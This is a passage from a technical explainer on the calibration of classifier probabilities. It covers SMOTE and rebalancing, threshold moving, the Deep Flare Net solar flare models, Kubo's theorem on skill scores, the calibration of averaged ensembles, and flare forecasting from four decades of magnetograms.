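Liu offers this explanation as a hypothesis, but theory supports its main premise. Intharah and colleagues cite proofs by Elreedy and colleagues that SMOTE's synthetic points do not in general follow the distribution of the real events. A 2013 study by Blagus and Lusa found that with many input variables, SMOTE preserves the average of the events but reduces their spread.

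Overcorrection probably contributes too. The boosted trees' ECE rose by only 0.007 under SMOTE, which suggests that most of their probabilities rose by far less than the factor the formula then removed. Either way, a developer who uses SMOTE needs real cases at the original base rate to recalibrate the model.

### Why SMOTE studies missed the problem

Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies from the SMOTE literature and found that none reported a measure of calibration. They searched the full texts for Brier scores, calibration errors and reliability diagrams. One study used the Brier score, but only inside its algorithm, to judge how hard each example was to classify.

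The most common measure was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of non-events correctly classified. Like the Peirce skill score, it depends on the threshold. Rebalancing makes a classifier predict the event more often, which usually raises the G-mean even if the ranking of the cases has not improved. In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no rebalancing in 636 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm. SMOTE had the better G-mean in 83.5% of them, the better ROC area in 49.7%, and the worse Brier score in 74%.

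Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied existing rebalancing methods to practical problems, and in 46 of them the test data had been rebalanced as well. On such data, an event follows about half of the 50% forecasts, so a reliability diagram would show good calibration. That calibration would not hold in use, where events are rarer. Only two of the 110 papers assessed calibration.

Of 14 medical studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling, nine found it worse with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

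### Moving the threshold instead

A 50% threshold is right only for a user whose cost–loss ratio is one half. When a model correctly gives a case a 2% probability, the usual complaint is that it never predicts the event, because no forecast reaches 50%. Lowering the threshold produces more positive predictions without retraining the model or distorting its probabilities.

In the ovarian study, the model trained on the original data detected 31% of the cancers at a threshold of 50% and correctly classified 96% of the benign tumours. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect as rebalancing. Both approaches detected 69% to 75% of the cancers and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign tumours. Intharah and colleagues found that choosing the threshold on the training data beat SMOTE even on the G-mean, by a median of 0.039 with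 random forests and 0.040 with boosted trees.

The odds formula explains the similarity. Balancing a 2% event to 50% and then predicting it whenever its probability exceeds 50% is the same rule as predicting it above 2% on the original scale. Anyone who rebalances and keeps the 50% threshold is therefore assuming, usually without noticing, that the user's cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. A user with a ratio of 10% would need a threshold of 84% on the balanced model's output.

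### What rebalancing can gain

Rebalancing sometimes improves the ranking of the cases, which moving the threshold cannot do. In Kovács's 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average ROC area from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. Stronger learners seem to gain less. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE made no clear difference to the ROC area of random forests or boosted trees, and it lowered the ROC area of TabPFN-3.5, a large model pretrained on synthetic tables, by a median of 0.017.

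*Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, 2015) explains how undersampling can also improve a ranking. Undersampling widens the differences between small probabilities, so that with b = 1/49 true probabilities of 1% and 2% become 33% and 50%, but it also makes the estimates noisier because the model learns from fewer cases. The ranking improves where the wider differences outweigh the added noise. At b = 1/49, undersampling widens differences only below a true probability of 12.5% and narrows them above it, so it may make lower-risk cases easier to rank and the highest-risk cases harder.

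The one clear gain in the study by Andersen and colleagues fits that pattern. They used 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements from intensive care, of which 1.85% were dangerously low. Undersampling raised a random forest's ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the cases with the highest scores, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The odds correction applies to undersampling, so it should reverse much of that rise, and it would leave the ROC area at 0.91.

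Liu's results are less encouraging for SMOTE followed by recalibration. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, but the ROC area fell to 0.848, just below that of the untreated models. The drop was partly because recalibration took 30% of the training data. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so we can't tell whether SMOTE contributed to the final result.

A more dependable advantage of undersampling is that it saves computing time when there are millions of non-events, and the classes need not be fully balanced to get it. How precisely a developer can measure the difference between events and non-events depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. For an input that varies equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is proportional to √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of events and non-events. With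 the 492 frauds, keeping one honest payment per fraud makes this error 41% larger than keeping all 284,315. Keeping ten per fraud makes it only 5% larger and still removes 98% of the data. With ten per fraud, the true odds are the model's odds multiplied by 4,920 / 284,315, or about 1/58.

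## Deep Flare Net: a yes-or-no solar flare model rebuilt to give probabilities

A solar flare is a burst of radiation from the strongly magnetic regions around sunspots. Forecasters sort flares by X-ray output into classes A, B, C, M and X, each starting at ten times the output of the one before. The X-rays reach Earth in eight minutes, so a useful warning has to come before the flare. A flare of M5 or above, with at least five times the output of the weakest M flare, blacks out shortwave radio on the daylit side of Earth, according to NICT, a Japanese research institute that issues daily flare forecasts.

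Researchers at NICT built two versions of a neural network that forecasts solar flares. They designed Deep Flare Net, or DeFN (2018), for yes-or-no decisions and gave flares a large class weight in training. For DeFN-R (2020), where R stands for "reliable", they removed the class weights so that the output would be a probability.

### The two models

*Deep Flare Net (DeFN) model for solar flare prediction* (Nishizuka, Sugiura and colleagues, 2018) used about 300,000 images that a NASA satellite took between 2010 and 2015. The team's software found the magnetically active regions and computed 79 features of each region every hour, such as its magnetic flux and its brightness one and two hours earlier. The team trained the network on data from 2010–2014 and tested it on data from 2015. Splitting by date matters because a region looks almost the same from one hour to the next, so a random split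 would put near-copies of the training cases into the test set.

One version of DeFN forecasts whether a region will produce a flare of class M or above within 24 hours, and another does the same for class C or above. Each outputs one number for a flare and one for no flare, adding up to 1, and picks the larger, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. There were about 50 quiet cases for every M-class case, so the team gave each M-class case a weight of 50. By the odds correction for class weights, an output of 50% then stands for a true probability of 1/51, or 2%. The M-class results for 2015 were:

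| Forecast | Flare | No flare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 963 | 4,382 | 5,345 |
| No | 54 | 25,937 | 25,991 |
| Total | 1,017 | 30,319 | 31,336 |

DeFN detected 95% of the flare cases and had a PSS of 0.80. A support vector machine with default settings had a PSS of 0.33, but it detected only 36% of the flare cases, so a lower threshold might have brought its PSS much closer to DeFN's.

A flare followed 18% of DeFN's yes forecasts and 0.2% of its no forecasts. Treating yes and no as probabilities of 100% and 0% gives a Brier skill score of −3.5. Replacing them with 18% and 0.2%, as with Finley's tornado forecasts, raises the score to +0.14, the highest possible from the yes-or-no forecasts alone.

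Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares*, trained DeFN-R on the same features with all weights set to 1. They also changed the number and size of the network's layers to raise the BSS, so comparing DeFN with DeFN-R does not isolate the effect of the weights. A later poster, *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares using Deep Neural Networks* (Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues, 2022), describes this redesign as trial and error and adds that removing the weights does not always make a model reliable. The team also used data from 2015 both to choose each model and to test it, so both models' scores are probably somewhat too good.

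### Almost the same ranking, very different probabilities

| | DeFN, class M+ | DeFN-R, class M+ | DeFN, class C+ | DeFN-R, class C+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3.2% | 3.2% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Highest PSS | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Threshold with the highest PSS | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

DeFN-R had a BSS of 0.30 for M-class flares and 0.41 for C-class flares. In the 2020 paper's reliability diagram for DeFN, the M-class points lie below the no-skill line, which runs halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the base rate. It runs there because a group of forecasts beats the base rate only if its observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate. For example, forecasts of 80% do better than always forecasting the 3.2% base rate only if flares occur in at least 42% of those cases.

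Nishizuka and colleagues repeated the DeFN-R test with six other dates separating the training and test data. Over all seven splits, the BSS ranged from 0.23 to 0.30 for M-class flares and from 0.35 to 0.46 for C-class flares. It was mostly lower when training ended before late 2014, probably because the training data then lacked many flares from the Sun's most active year. These ranges understate the uncertainty because the seven test periods all end in December 2015 and so overlap. The count of 1,017 M-class cases also exaggerates the evidence, because the cases are hourly snapshots that add up to only about 42 days of regions about to flare.

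The 2022 poster compares these scores with those of human forecasters at NOAA, the US weather agency, who had a BSS of 0.26 for M-class flares and 0.28 for C-class flares. DeFN-R's lead of 0.04 for M-class flares is smaller than the variation in its scores across splits, so only its C-class lead looks substantial.

### Kubo's theorem

DeFN-R has its highest PSS at thresholds close to the base rates. Kubo, who worked on both versions of the network, had proved in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) that a calibrated forecast has its highest PSS when the threshold equals the base rate.

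Let b be the base rate. Let p₁(x) be the density of the forecast value x among events, and p₀(x) its density among non-events. With a threshold t, the detection rate is the area under p₁ above t, and the false detection rate is the area under p₀ above t. So

PSS(t) = ∫ₜ¹ ( p₁(x) − p₀(x) ) dx,

and its slope is p₀(t) − p₁(t). Bayes' rule gives the frequency of events after a forecast of x, and calibration requires that frequency to be x:

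b p₁(x) / ( b p₁(x) + (1 − b) p₀(x) ) = x.

Solving this for p₀ and putting the result into the slope gives

p₀(t) − p₁(t) = p₁(t) × (b − t) / ( (1 − b) t ).

The sign depends only on b − t. The PSS therefore rises or stays level until the threshold reaches the base rate, then falls or stays level. The proof does not depend on the shapes of the two densities.

The cost–loss rule leads to the same result. PSS suits a user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate, so that user should act whenever the calibrated probability is above the base rate.

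### Why the converse fails

A peak at the base rate does not prove that a forecast is calibrated. Suppose that events follow a forecast of x with frequency g(x) instead of x. The same steps then give a slope with the sign of b − g(t). The PSS still peaks at b if g is below b for all forecasts below b and above b for all forecasts above it. Kubo's counterexample is

g(x) = b^(1−β) x^β, with β between 0 and 1.

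With a base rate of 10% and β = 0.6, events follow 2.5% of the 1% forecasts, 10% of the 10% forecasts and 26% of the 50% forecasts. This forecaster is badly overconfident, but its PSS still peaks at a probability threshold of exactly 10%.

The theorem thus checks only one point of the reliability diagram. If the observed frequency rises with the forecast, the PSS is highest when the threshold is set at the forecast probability whose observed frequency equals the base rate. For DeFN, this means M-class flares followed only about 3% of the forecasts near 52%.

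The check also needs the right base rate. Kubo points out that PSS alone gives no information about calibration, because it depends only on how the forecasts are distributed among events and among non-events. If events became ten times rarer and those two distributions stayed the same, the PSS curve would not change, but its peak would no longer be at the base rate.

### Synthetic forecasts and ten flare models

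Kubo tested the theorem on three artificial sets of 10,000 forecasts, each with a base rate of 10%. The first set was calibrated by construction. Its PSS peaked near 10%, and all the points in its reliability diagram fell within the 99% consistency bars, the range that chance would explain. In the second set, events followed a forecast of x with frequency 0.4x², which equals 10% at x = 50%. Its PSS peaked near 50%, and its points were far from the diagonal. The third set used the counterexample with β = 0.6. Its PSS peaked near 10% even though its reliability diagram showed poor calibration, as the theory predicts.

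Kubo then examined ten flare models that Barnes, Leka and colleagues (2016) had compared in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I*. That team gave every model the same solar images from 2000–2005, and the forecasts Kubo used were probabilities of a C-class or larger flare within 24 hours. Kubo rated six of the reliability diagrams as relatively good. For those six models, the threshold with the highest PSS differed from the base rate by 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points. For the four models with poor diagrams, it was 15 to 39 points above the base rate, a sign that the forecasts were too high.

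All ten models fit the theorem, though Kubo made the "good" and "poor" judgments from the diagrams. Kubo left out the larger flares because there were too few to judge calibration. The test is therefore hardest to apply to the rarest events, where a few cases can move the peak a long way.

### How training for PSS spoils the probabilities

Barnes and colleagues had already suggested that several machine-learning models forecast too many flares because their developers had generally optimised them for a yes-or-no score with the threshold fixed at 50%. For a rare event, the threshold with the highest PSS is far below 50%. Optimising a model with the threshold fixed at 50% can therefore raise its probabilities until the right regions exceed that threshold. The resulting yes-or-no forecasts are good, but the probabilities are much too high.

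The effect on the Brier score can be very large. A neural network called SMART2 had a BSS of −4.31 for M-class flares within 12 hours, which had a base rate of 3.1%. Forecasting 39% for every region on every day would have scored about the same. For flares of M5 and above, SMART2's BSS was −11.2. The best BSS for M-class flares in the comparison was 0.14, from a statistical method designed to estimate probabilities.

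PSS and calibration conflict only when the threshold is fixed. If the threshold can vary, the highest PSS depends only on how the model ranks cases, so a developer can train for calibrated probabilities and then use the base rate as the threshold. DeFN-R lost little this way, with a highest PSS of 0.77 against DeFN's 0.80. Some developers now publish both kinds of score. *SHAPE* (2026), which describes a newer flare model, reports a PSS of 0.35, a BSS of 0.16 and a reliability diagram for M-class flares over a 100-day test. According to the paper, the model has not clearly beaten the simplest baseline, persistence, which assumes that current conditions will continue, even though the BSS suggests that the model is useful.

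### Could the odds correction have replaced retraining?

Nishizuka and colleagues mention that recalibration is uncommon in space-weather forecasting, and they retrained the network instead. Dividing DeFN's odds by its class weight would have been much less work. Their papers do not include this calculation, but it can be done roughly from the published thresholds.

PSS for M-class flares was highest at an output of 52%, which has odds of 1.083. The correction divides these odds by 50, which gives 0.0217, or a probability of 2.1%. This is close to the base rate of 3.2%.

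The Heidke skill score allows a second check, higher up the scale. It measures how far the accuracy exceeds that of random answers with the same number of yeses. If the threshold drops just enough to include more cases with probability t, the numerator of the score changes in proportion to 2(t − b) and the denominator in proportion to 1 − 2b. At the peak, the ratio of these changes equals the score itself, so a calibrated forecast whose highest Heidke score is K reaches it at

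t = b + K(1 − 2b)/2.

The highest Heidke scores were 0.51 for DeFN and 0.48 for DeFN-R on M-class flares, and 0.57 for both on C-class flares. The table compares the thresholds at the peaks:

| Flares and score | DeFN | DeFN after the odds correction | DeFN-R | A calibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M+, PSS | 52% | 2.1% | 4% | 3.2% |
| M+, Heidke | 90% | 15% | 24% | 26–27% |
| C+, PSS | 50% | 20% | 22% | 19.6% |
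| C+, Heidke | 64% | 31% | 42% | 37% |

The C-class figures assume a weight of 4, as given in the 2018 paper and in *Operational Solar Flare Prediction Model Using Deep Flare Net* (Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues, 2021). The 2020 paper gives 12, but that would turn the 50% threshold into 7.7%, far from the base rate, so 4 is more likely to be right.

The correction removes most of the error, but it goes too far for M-class flares. When the corrected forecast was 15%, flares occurred about 27% of the time. Dividing the odds by 30 instead of 50 would fit both M-class rows better, giving 3.5% and 23%. One possible reason is how the team chose the network. They kept the training round with the highest PSS on the 2015 data at a threshold of 50%, which favours a network whose PSS peaks near that threshold. If the weight of 50 had had exactly its theoretical effect, PSS would have peaked at 63%.

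A developer could estimate the right divisor, a single constant, from a separate year of data, so retraining was probably unnecessary for calibration. The correction would also have kept DeFN's ranking, which had a slightly higher ROC area for M-class flares than DeFN-R's (0.96 against 0.93). But these checks cover only two points on each curve, and a Brier score for the corrected forecasts would be stronger evidence.

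### Weighted outputs on a public forecast page

DeFN has run in real time since January 2019, with a new forecast every six hours. Its web page shows a percentage for each active region, like a rain forecast. Nishizuka and colleagues warn that these percentages are not real frequencies and that 50% stands for the base rate.

They also note that the M-class percentage can exceed the C-class one, which is impossible for real probabilities because every flare of class M or above also counts as class C or above. The excess arises because the two versions have different weights. If a region's true probabilities are 10% for class M and 30% for class C, weights of 50 and 4 turn them into 85% and 63%.

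Combining regions makes the distortion worse. The page computes the probability of a flare anywhere on the visible Sun as

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ),

where P₁ to Pₙ are the outputs for the n regions. A result of 50% or more triggers a "Warning" and 80% or more "Danger flares". Suppose there are five regions, each with a true M-class probability of 0.5%. With the full effect of the weight, each output is 20%, and the formula gives 67%, enough for a warning. The true probability for the whole Sun is 2.5%. Dividing the odds of the combined figure by 50 gives 4%, which is still too high, so the correction has to come before the regions are combined.

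*Operational Solar Flare Predictions and Evaluations using Deep Flare Net*, a later poster by Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues (2024), gives the real-time record up to June 2023. For M-class flares, DeFN had 483 hits, 979 false alarms, 65 misses and 4,484 correct noes, a PSS of 0.70. A flare followed 33% of the yeses, compared with 18% in the 2015 test. This share rose because the base rate was higher, at 9.1% instead of 3.2%, probably because these forecasts were for the whole Sun rather than for single regions. DeFN's PSS was lower than in the 2015 test, so it had not become better at distinguishing flares from non-flares. A user who took a yes to mean an 18% chance of a flare, based on the 2015 test, would have underestimated the risk by almost half.

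NICT offers both models. The 2024 poster recommends DeFN for users who worry most about missing a flare, and DeFN-R for those who want a probability or want to set their own threshold. The first group can also use DeFN-R with a threshold of about 2%.

### A better Brier skill score with a worse diagram

Nishizuka and colleagues warn that the reliability diagram sometimes gets worse as the BSS improves. They explain that most forecasts of a rare event are low probabilities, so the network gains most by fitting those first.

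Suppose that 30,000 low forecasts are each one percentage point too high, and that 100 forecasts of 80% are perfectly calibrated. Correcting the low forecasts reduces the sum of squared errors by 30,000 × 0.01² = 3. If the same change in the network means that only 63 of the 100 forecasts of 80% are followed by a flare, the reliability part of the sum rises by 100 × 0.17² = 2.9. With resolution unchanged, the BSS improves slightly. On the reliability diagram, the point for the low forecasts barely moves, but the point for the 80% forecasts falls 17 percentage points below the diagonal.

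The exchange benefits most users, because a one-point error matters a great deal when a decision depends on whether the probability is 2% or 3%. But a user with a cost–loss ratio of 70% would act on the 80% forecasts and lose money on average. DeFN-R's diagrams varied most between the seven splits at forecasts above 40%, where there are few cases, so users who act only at high probabilities have the least reason to rely on its forecasts.

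## Forty years of solar images: ensembles, more data and pretraining

DeFN-R learned from only a few years of images and issued too few high-probability forecasts to check properly. To include more flares, van der Sande, Muñoz Jaramillo and Chatterjee (2023), in *Probabilistic solar flare forecasting using historical magnetogram data*, used daily images going back to 1975. They also trained five models and combined the outputs. An ensemble usually forecasts better than its members, but the combined forecast may be badly calibrated even when every member is well calibrated.

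### What a vote measures

Suppose ten classifiers should each output yes when an event is more likely than not, and no otherwise. If all ten are correct, the share of yes outputs is 0% on a day when the true risk is 10%, and 100% on a day when it is 51%. Better training therefore pushes the share towards 0% or 100%, away from the true risk.

The vote measures how much the members agree on which side of the threshold a day falls. It can still serve as a score for recalibration, because a day with a split vote is probably riskier than one with ten "no" votes.

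In a weather ensemble, by contrast, each member simulates one way the weather could develop. If the simulations are realistic, an event with a 10% risk should occur in about 10% of them. The share of Aardvark's 49 forecasts that showed an event could therefore serve as the event's probability.

### Why an average can be too timid

Averaging the members' probabilities avoids the problem with thresholds but creates another. For example, an event might have a base rate of 2%, with two forecasters who each watch for a different warning sign. Each sign appears before half of the events and about 4% of the non-events. The signs are conditionally independent, meaning that seeing one does not change the probability of the other, either among events or among non-events.

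A forecaster who sees their sign says 20%, and one who does not says 1.05%. Both are perfectly calibrated. In odds, a sign multiplies the chance of the event by 12.25, from 1/49 to 1/4. If both signs appear, the odds rise by the same factor again, to 3.06, which is a probability of 75%. The average of the two forecasts is still 20%. Over 10,000 days, the rounded figures are:

| Signs present | Days | Events | Average forecast | Event frequency |
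|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66 | 50 | 20% | 75% |
| One | 867 | 100 | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Neither | 9,066 | 50 | 1.05% | 0.55% |

The average forecast is far too low when both signs are present and about twice the observed frequency when neither is. Each forecaster alone has a BSS of 0.09, and the average has 0.13. Replacing the three averages with the frequencies in the last column would raise the BSS to 0.23.

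If both forecasters had watched the same sign, two forecasts of 20% would hold no more evidence than one, and the correct combined forecast would be 20%. The two numbers are the same in either case, so whoever combines them has to know what information each was based on. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue that differences between people's forecasts often come more from different information than from random error. Averaging works well against random error, but it wastes some of the benefit of having different information.

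### The theorem

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this happens with any calibrated forecasts. If two or more of them differ, no weighted average of them is calibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. A short argument for two forecasts uses a quantity from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*:

D = E[ (Y − p)² − p(1 − p) ].

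Among cases with a calibrated forecast of p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), so D is zero. If p₁ and p₂ are both calibrated, expanding the squares shows that their plain average has

D = −½ E[ (p₁ − p₂)² ].

This is negative if the two forecasts ever differ, so the average cannot be calibrated. A negative D means the squared errors are smaller than the forecasts imply, so the average is underconfident.

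Averaging nevertheless improves the Brier score. McAfee and Barnes (2025) show in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that the Brier score of the average equals the members' mean Brier score minus the mean variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore lowers the Brier score more when the members disagree more, but if the members are calibrated, their disagreement also makes the average miscalibrated.

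Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the average with a curve from the beta distribution, even when every member is calibrated. This restores calibration but doesn't recover the information lost in averaging. Forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same average as two forecasts of 10%, so no recalibration of the average can distinguish the two cases, although their true risks may differ. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* describes stacking as the alternative, in which a further model takes all the members' forecasts as inputs. Stacking has more parameters to estimate, which is a drawback when events are few.

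### Recalibrating the members or the combination

Rahaman and Thiery tested the order of the two steps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They recalibrated with temperature scaling. The ECE here concerns the probability of whichever class the network considers likeliest:

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
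| Their average | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 |
| Average first, then recalibration | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.77 |

The original networks were overconfident, and averaging their forecasts offset part of that. Once each network was calibrated, averaging only made the forecasts underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) explains why. The averaged forecast's probability for its top class cannot exceed the mean of the members' probabilities for their own top classes. If the members are calibrated, that mean equals their mean accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident. Here, averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points.

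*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) compared the same two orders, combining first and recalibrating first, for an ensemble of flu forecasts. Both improved on the original ensemble, and combining first gave the better logarithmic score.

More recent results mostly agree. McAfee and Barnes trained 100 networks to predict the El Niño cycle in a simulated climate, up to two years ahead. The ensemble was fairly well calibrated, but its ECE was worse than that of almost every member because its probabilities were too low. Temperature scaling after averaging brought the ECE back into the members' range. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared tuning the ensemble as a whole with tuning each member separately, using image, graph, table and text data. Tuning the whole ensemble generally did as well or better, though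 the size of the gain varied a lot.

They also point out that recalibrating the combination requires cases that none of the members trained on. If each member holds out a different part of the data, as in cross-validation, no such cases exist. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest letting the held-out parts overlap, which leaves more data for training than one shared held-out set and still allows some joint checking.

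Recalibrating after averaging can also make forecasts worse. In a test on German credit data, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* averaged a logistic regression and a random forest, then fitted a flexible increasing map on separate cases. The logarithmic score worsened from 0.52 to 0.75, and the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.18. A map with one or two parameters would have been less likely to overfit.

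Temperature scaling is a poor choice for very rare events, and none of these tests involved one. In the example with two signs, the 20% forecast has to rise to 75% and the 1.05% forecast has to fall to 0.55%, but any temperature that lowers the 1.05% forecast also lowers the 20% forecast. Platt's sigmoid, applied to the log odds, can correct both.

### Medians

The median of five forecasts is the middle one, so for forecasts of 2%, 3%, 4%, 30% and 60% it is 4%, while the average is about 20%. The median is the better choice if the two high forecasts come from badly trained networks, but it discards the warning if those networks detected a real danger that the others missed. Rahaman and Thiery tried medians, and averages without the most extreme members, and found no consistent gain over plain averaging.

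### 15,800 days of magnetograms

A magnetogram is a map of the magnetic field on the visible face of the Sun. Van der Sande and colleagues collected magnetograms from five instruments, one for each of 15,800 days between 1975 and 2022. The newest instrument, HMI, has operated since 2010 on the satellite that supplied DeFN's images. Fewer than 750 flares of class M or above occurred in the HMI years, but the full record has nearly ten times as many.

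The older instruments are less sharp, and their scales differ. The team smoothed the images to a similar resolution, rotated and resized them, and multiplied the field strengths from Mount Wilson Observatory by 2, a factor they call rough. Other researchers have inferred factors between 0.5 and 6 for matching Mount Wilson to a later instrument.

The event was a flare of class M or above anywhere on the visible Sun within 24 hours. Such a flare followed about one day in five, so the event was not especially rare over the whole record. Neither class weights nor undersampling improved the forecasts.

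The model uses a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, to turn a magnetogram of 128 by 128 pixels into one number. A logistic regression then combines this number with ten measurements, four from the magnetogram and six from the record of recent flares. On held-out data, logistic regression without the network's output had a BSS of 0.19 with the four magnetic measurements, 0.24 with the flare history and 0.26 with all ten. The network alone had 0.22, and the full model 0.27. Most of the skill therefore came from the ten measurements, especially the flare history.

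The team reserved November and December of every year, and all of 2016 and 2017, for the final test. They used data from mid-September to the end of October to choose between designs. They divided the remaining data into five parts, then trained each of the five ensemble members on four parts and validated it on the other. Before the final test, they retrained the members with the mid-September to October data included.

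### Bayesian binning

The team recalibrated each member separately and then took the median. Their method, Bayesian binning into quantiles, sorts the calibration days by score and divides them into bins with equal numbers of days. Each bin's probability is the share of its days that had a flare, adjusted slightly by a prior. Using few bins would give very different days the same probability, but using many would base each probability on only a handful of flares, so the method averages versions with different numbers of bins. It gives more weight to versions that fit the data better after allowing for their extra parameters.

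Suppose a day with a high score falls into bins with flare frequencies of 50%, 60% and 70% in three versions with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The calibrated probability is the weighted average, 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.61, or 61%.

Because every output is an average of bin frequencies, the highest possible forecast depends on how often flares followed the highest scores. When flares are scarce, there may be enough data for only a few wide bins. The top bin then includes milder days along with the most dangerous ones, which lowers the highest forecast.

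The steps follow the same order that did badly on CIFAR-100, but that order probably did less harm here. The five members have the same design and inputs. Each trained on four parts of the data, and any two shared three of those parts. Their differences are mostly random error rather than separate evidence, and their scores varied little. The team did not test the other order. That would have required days that no member had trained on, and the final retraining used the September and October data that could have filled this role.

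### The full history against the modern instrument

The team trained the same design once on the full history and once on HMI data alone:

| Test days | Training data | BSS | ECE | Largest error in any bin | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec, 1975–2022 | Full history | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Nov–Dec, 1975–2022 | HMI only | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Nov–Dec, 2010–2022 | Full history | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
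| Nov–Dec, 2010–2022 | HMI only | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| All of 2016–2017 | Full history | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| All of 2016–2017 | HMI only | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Over 1975–2022, the two models ranked the days almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of about 0.875 and 0.865. Much of the 0.11 gap in BSS must therefore come from calibration. The reliability term lies between the square of the ECE and the ECE times the largest bin error, so miscalibration lowered the HMI-only model's BSS by between 0.04 and 0.16.

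The likely cause is the change in base rate. The published Brier scores and skill scores imply that flares followed about 20% of the test days in the full period but only about 13% of those since 2010. A model trained only on the quieter years would give probabilities that are too low for the busier ones, and the difference between the two base rates is close to the HMI-only model's ECE of 0.08. Recalibrating that model on older data might have corrected much of the miscalibration without retraining the network.

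On the 2010–2022 test days, the HMI-only model had the lower ECE but also the lower BSS. It was easier to calibrate because its forecasts never went above 45% and it was trained on years with the same flare rate as the test. The full-history model separated the days better, with forecasts up to 83%, but some of those were probably too high for a quieter Sun. By the same bounds as before, perfect recalibration could have raised its BSS from 0.22 to at most about 0.25, and that of the HMI-only model from 0.18 to at most about 0.19. The full-history model's advantage in these years was therefore resolution. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 50% could act on some of its forecasts but on none of the HMI-only model's.

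The team also varied the number of years in the training data. For most scores, the largest improvement came between 12 and 26 years, or roughly from one cycle of solar activity to two. The highest forecast rose steadily with more years of data.

These tests are easier than real forecasting in one respect. The training data included the other months of nearly every test year, so it reflected how active the Sun was around each November and December. A model in daily use has to forecast a solar cycle that has not yet happened.

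### The quiet years

A flare of class M or above followed only 27 of 729 days in 2016–2017, or 3.7%. Both models still beat the base rate, with a BSS of 0.13, but the extra decades of data gave no advantage. Their ECE of 0.03 or 0.04 is about the same as the 0.037 that a forecast of 0% every day would have had. The largest bin errors were 0.46 and 0.66, so some of the higher forecasts were badly wrong, though with so few flares those bins held few days.

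van der Sande and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using 2016–2017 as a benchmark, because a model tuned to such a quiet period would do worse over a longer one. That is a good reason not to tune a model on these years. They remain useful as a test, since users need forecasts in quiet years too and this was the only one of the three tests in which the event was rare.

### Pretraining on magnetic flux

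A network that must learn about flares from a few thousand examples may do better if it first learns an easier task. Climate researchers do this by training on moderate heatwaves before extreme ones. Van der Sande and colleagues first trained their network to classify whether the total magnetic flux in an image, which tends to be higher before flares, was above a fixed threshold. They then trained it on flares, starting from the resulting weights.

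They also tried a label that combined flux with flare size. On a day with a flux of 15 million units (gauss times square megametres), any flare of M1 or above counted as an event. With half that flux, only an X1 flare or larger counted. The results on held-out data, before recalibration and with the standard deviation across the five members in brackets, were:

| Pretraining | BSS | ECE | Largest error in any bin |
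|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.07) |
| Flux above a threshold | 0.21 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.13 (0.09) |
| Flux and flare size combined | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.38 (0.13) |

The gain of 0.01 in BSS is no larger than the variation between members. The drop in the largest bin error looks larger, but this error depends on a single bin, often one with few days in it, and it varied widely. The unchanged ECE suggests that pretraining made little difference to most forecasts. Van der Sande and colleagues describe the gain as marginal.

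The combined label may have done worse because it still depends on what the Sun did next, which the image shows only in part. The flux label can be determined from the image alone. It also gives the network little information that the logistic regression lacks, since total flux is one of the regression's ten inputs.

### When recalibration hurt

The team reported the pretraining results without recalibration because Bayesian binning had made them worse. In a later comparison in the same paper, recalibrating the network pretrained on flux lowered the BSS from 0.21 to 0.19, raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.04 and raised the largest bin error from 0.13 to 0.19.

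Recalibration did help once the team augmented the training data by randomly flipping the images from top to bottom and reversing their magnetic polarity. The recalibrated network then had a BSS of 0.22 and an ECE of 0.02.

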